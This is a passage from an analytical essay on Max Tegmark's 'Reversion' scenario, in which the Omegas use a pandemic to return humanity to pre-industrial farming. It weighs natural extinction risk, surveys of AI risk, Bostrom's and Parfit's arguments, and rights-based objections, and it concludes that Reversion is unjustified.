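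Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how rare they must be from how long humans have already survived. If the chance of extinction is p every year, then

chance of survival = (1 − p)^years

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, a species would have only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance would be about one in a million, which practically rules out a risk that high. The genus *Homo* has lasted about 2 million years, and applying the one-in-ten standard to that record gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000.

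The same formula gives the survivors' chances of avoiding natural extinction:

| Years after Reversion | p = 1 in 14,000 | p = 1 in 87,000 | p = 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 89% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 32% | 89% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 0.001% | 32% |

All three values of p are upper limits, so if the limits hold, the real chances should be better than those in the table.

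The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that the survivors face no greater natural danger than their ancestors did. This seems reasonable for 100 million farmers, who would far outnumber early humans. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across very different environments. The limits don't cover dangers that people create, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think are probably larger than the natural ones. Reversion removes many of these, including nuclear war, but it may leave others, such as a damaged climate or the Omegas' own pathogen.

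The record may also be biased, since only a surviving species can look back at its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this bias in several ways. When a single chance development could lead to science at any time, the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. It became severe only if early science was almost impossible, which they find implausible.

The record of individual disasters is also fairly reassuring. Asteroids at least 5 kilometers across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, so the chance of one during a 1,250-year Reversion is about 1 in 5,000. Very large volcanic eruptions are more common, but they don't necessarily threaten extinction. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

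Tegmark's other two time limits are even more remote. He says it would be naive to expect people to resemble today's humans in 100 million years, since our species has existed for less than 1 percent of that time. The warming Sun will boil off Earth's water in about a billion years. Both points are correct and rule out a Reversion that lasts forever. But the typical species in the human family lasted less than a million years, by the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, so neither limit is likely to be what ends a Reversion.

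### Which ending comes first?

People would probably rediscover technology before a natural catastrophe drove humanity extinct. If rediscovery takes 1,250 years and the yearly risk of natural extinction is 1 in 87,000, the chance of extinction before then is 1.4 percent. If the Omegas erase agriculture and rediscovery takes 5,000 years, the chance is about 6 percent. It rises to 32 percent if rediscovery takes 33,000 years, the slow end of Rodriguez's pessimistic range. She puts the odds of recovery higher, at 97 to 99.99 percent, because she uses a lower yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000.

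Even if the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, rediscovering the lost technology would have to take about 60,000 years before extinction became more likely to happen first. Rediscovery could take that long if the Industrial Revolution was extraordinarily lucky, or if the climate made farming impossible for a very long time. Otherwise, Reversion would delay superintelligence by perhaps one to several thousand years, but wouldn't prevent it permanently.

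## Whether Reversion would be desirable

Tegmark describes Reversion without recommending it. Anyone who did want it would have to defend four premises:

1. Superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.
2. No milder measure would stop people from building it.
3. Reversion would stop them.
4. What survives would be worth the cost.

### Is anything so drastic necessary?

Most experts don't think catastrophe is probable. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 0.38 percent. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and opinion has since become more pessimistic. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate, with no time limit, was 10 percent, double that of the previous survey.

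Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think doom is almost certain. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to prepare for it, which is close to the opposite of giving up technology.

A defender of Reversion could argue that even a 10 percent chance of losing everything is too high. This is a good argument for caution. But Reversion would kill nearly everyone for certain, so justifying it requires either a much higher risk or a reason to care far more about extinction than about billions of deaths.

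The second premise is easier to defend, at least for today's governments. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power more widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that even the project's researchers think people can only slow superintelligence down. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. For example, countries might cheat in secret, or hardware might improve until anyone could run a superintelligence on a home computer.

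Tegmark is now more hopeful about stopping one technology at a time. In TheBlaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, he argues that altering human beings became so stigmatized that "it just didn't happen". That isn't quite true, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Stigma has kept such experiments rare, which may be enough for gene editing but not for superintelligence, because even one uncontrolled system could do too much harm.

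However, the premise that milder measures can't be enforced has to be true for whoever carries out Reversion. Today's governments may be unable to enforce a milder measure, but they couldn't carry out Reversion either. The Omegas could carry out Reversion, but they wouldn't need to, because a group that can empty every city on Earth can also confiscate every AI chip.

### What a delay is worth

The third premise is true only for a while, since Reversion probably delays superintelligence by one to several thousand years. A delay could still be valuable if it made the next attempt safer. Let x be the chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligence now, y the chance of catastrophe when the survivors' descendants build it, and s the chance that humanity survives until then. Someone who cared only about how things turn out in the end should prefer Reversion if

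s × (1 − y) > 1 − x

Suppose s is 98.6 percent, which allows for a 1.4 percent chance of natural extinction over 1,250 years. If x is 50 percent, y has to be below about 49.3 percent, so the second attempt needs to be only slightly safer than the first.

But nothing in Reversion makes a later attempt at superintelligence safer. The Omegas erase everything anyone has learned about controlling AI, including how they controlled Prometheus. If y is the same as x, Reversion is the worse choice at every level of risk below 100 percent, because humanity faces the same risk later and might die out while waiting. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work shows that even very long delays can in theory be best for future generations if they lower the risk of existential catastrophe, but Reversion doesn't lower that risk.

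### Why someone might prefer it to extinction

Reversion looks better if the only alternative is extinction. Discussing his conquerors scenario, where AI kills everyone, Tegmark argues that from a cosmic perspective, killing 100 percent of humans would be more than 10 percent worse than killing 90 percent. Extinction would also prevent all their descendants from living, perhaps over billions of years and on an enormous number of planets. He adds that extinction may seem somewhat less terrible to religious people who expect to go to heaven anyway.

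The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) between three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion.

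The Omegas kill 98.7 percent of humanity, so Reversion is very close to Parfit's middle outcome. Someone who agrees with him can consistently think that Reversion would be among the worst things ever to happen and that extinction would be much worse. But Parfit was ranking outcomes, and he put peace first. His comparison doesn't show that anyone may kill 99 percent of people to reduce the risk of extinction. The comparison also depends on the survivors eventually having a long and civilized future.

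That future may be shorter than Parfit hoped. A forum summary of *High Risk, Low Reward* describes a simple model in which humanity risks extinction every century. In this model, eliminating one century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, because if the risk is high, humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and if it is low, there is little to eliminate.

The conclusion changes if humanity only has to get through one dangerous period and is safe afterwards. But Reversion sends humanity back to before that period, so the descendants still have to go through it. If they are likely to fail, the main benefit of Reversion is the time in between. A population of 100 million lasting 1,250 years would live a total of 125 billion years. The pandemic takes away about 300 billion years of life, if its victims would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average. Population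 growth would narrow the gap or even close it, but Reversion is a bad choice unless the victims were about to die anyway.

### What people alive today would lose

Bostrom looks at superintelligence from the point of view of people who already exist, and deliberately sets future generations aside. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence with a chance x of killing everyone therefore increases average life expectancy if

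(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research is making progress, but in most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. Never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and safety research is making almost no progress.

Reversion does terribly by this standard. It kills as many people at once as now die in about 120 years. Only 1.3 percent survive, so even if the survivors lived another 40 years, people alive today would live about six more months on average. By Bostrom's formula, launching a superintelligence would be better for existing people unless it was more than 99.96 percent likely to kill them all. Even if the superintelligence didn't lengthen anyone's life, Reversion would be better only if that risk was above 98.7 percent.

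Few people would accept such high risks. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and "abhorrent". The formula also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, though many people would object far more to the second if someone chose it for them. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics, and accepts that people also care about their children, which favors waiting longer. Even someone who gave only moderate weight to the interests of existing people would reject Reversion, because it sacrifices nearly all of them.

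### Rights and consent

Many people would reject Reversion without these calculations. The Omegas murder 7.5 billion people who have done nothing wrong, and they choose their victims by what those people know. Anyone who believes that people have a right not to be killed for others' benefit will think this is wrong even if it works.

Some philosophers who believe in such rights make exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. A defender might say that everybody would have died anyway, and that a person facing certain death should prefer a small chance of survival. But the Omegas don't choose survivors by lottery, so a nurse or an electrician has no chance and no reason to agree. The exception would also require the catastrophe to be almost certain and the killing to be necessary, but the Omegas have other options.

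The survivors don't consent either, since the Omegas deceive them from the start. Their descendants born 800 years after Reversion may have a weaker complaint against the Omegas. Parfit pointed out that big decisions change which people are born. Without Reversion, these descendants would never have existed, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that Reversion made them worse off. This argument doesn't weaken the complaints of the dead or the first survivors.

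### Life on the survivors' farms

The survivors' descendants would lose many of their children. In a 2013 review of historical and hunter-gatherer societies, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson found that about 27 percent of babies died in their first year and about 46 percent of children died before growing up. Today, about 4 percent die before they are 15. If the population stayed at 100 million, with 40 births per thousand people each year, about 1.8 million children would die every year at the historical rate. Over 1,250 years, that would be about 2.3 billion deaths, compared with about 200 million at today's rate.

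They would also have little protection against epidemics and bad harvests. Plague reached the Mediterranean in 541 and kept coming back for two centuries. A village whose crops failed could not easily bring in grain from far away. But the survivors would have more land than medieval farmers had, and they wouldn't catch smallpox, which doctors had eradicated by 1980. The Omegas could also teach them to boil water and wash their hands, though Tegmark doesn't say whether they do.

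Some critics of industrial society would still like parts of this life. The American writer John Zerzan, a leading anarcho-primitivist, wants people to abandon civilization altogether. He argues that domination and alienation go back to farming and even to symbolic thought, including numbers and the measurement of time. By his standards, Reversion does not go far enough, because the survivors still farm.

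Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he argued that people need to pursue serious goals by their own efforts, and that industrial society leaves them with artificial goals and little control over their lives. He thought nobody could keep the good parts of technology without the bad, so he wanted a revolution to destroy the whole system. He accepted that its collapse would cause great suffering. He also admitted that people in primitive societies couldn't do much about disease, but he thought they could accept it stoically.

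Small communities and work with visible results are real benefits, and many people miss them. But an adult who stoically accepts the risk of disease is in a different position from a four-year-old who dies of it. These benefits also don't require a high death rate, since the Amish have them along with access to modern hospitals.

### When a long Reversion becomes a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom counted "permanent stagnation" as one. In that case humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology possible. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counted the "unrecovered collapse" of civilization, meaning a world without things like writing, cities and law.

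A Reversion that lasted 1,250 years would be neither stagnation by Bostrom's definition nor a collapse by Ord's, because people would recover. A permanent Reversion would be stagnation, but it is less clear that it would be a collapse, since the survivors could keep writing and laws though they would lose their cities. If the Omegas also erased farming and nobody ever rediscovered it, the result would clearly be both.

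The Omegas face a tradeoff over how long Reversion should last. A short Reversion leaves humanity's future open but soon brings back the danger of superintelligence. A longer one prevents superintelligence for longer but gives natural disasters more time to cause extinction. A Reversion that never ended would be the kind of catastrophe its defenders wanted to avoid.

Repeating Reversion wouldn't help. If the risk from superintelligence justified it once, the leaders of a later civilization facing the same risk would have the same reason to kill nearly everyone again. Bostrom calls such a never-ending cycle "recurrent collapse" and counts it as another form of permanent stagnation.

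This objection matters less to people who don't think humanity needs to reach technological maturity. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction and collapse are bad according to many more moral theories than a technological plateau is. Someone who only wanted people to have decent lives might be content with a world that stayed at today's level of technology forever, but would find it harder to accept one where almost half of children died.

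### What people say they want

There is little useful evidence about how many people would choose Reversion. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) collected answers from 14,866 people on whether they wanted superintelligence and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been quite unlike the general public. The survey's web page also offers the one-line summaries as a quick guide, so some respondents may not have known that Reversion involved a pandemic.

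Even those of Tegmark's friends and colleagues who liked one of his scenarios usually disliked something about it. Americans want limits on AI, but much milder ones than Reversion would impose. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that three-quarters of U.S. adults wanted strong regulation, preferably like the rules for medicines.

### A voluntary version

A voluntary Reversion would avoid the worst objections, since nobody would have to kill or deceive anyone. People could decide for themselves whether the simpler life was worth the risk of disease. Their children would have no say, but could leave as adults, as Amish children can, if a modern society still existed somewhere.

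The trouble is that this would hardly prevent superintelligence, since anyone who kept modern technology could still build it.

Even if everyone agreed to give up technology, they couldn't do it quickly. Early medieval farming could not feed 8 billion people, so the population would have to shrink first. If women had one child each on average, the population would roughly halve every generation and take about 190 years to fall to 100 million. Until then, people would need modern farming and some other way to prevent superintelligence. If they found one that worked for 190 years, they would have much less reason to give up other technology.

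A more honest Reversion might at least improve the next attempt, if people left their descendants a clear warning about superintelligence without instructions for building it. The warning might lead them to rediscover technology sooner, because they would know such machines were possible. But it could also make them more careful, and a small reduction in their eventual risk would be worth more than several extra centuries of ignorance.
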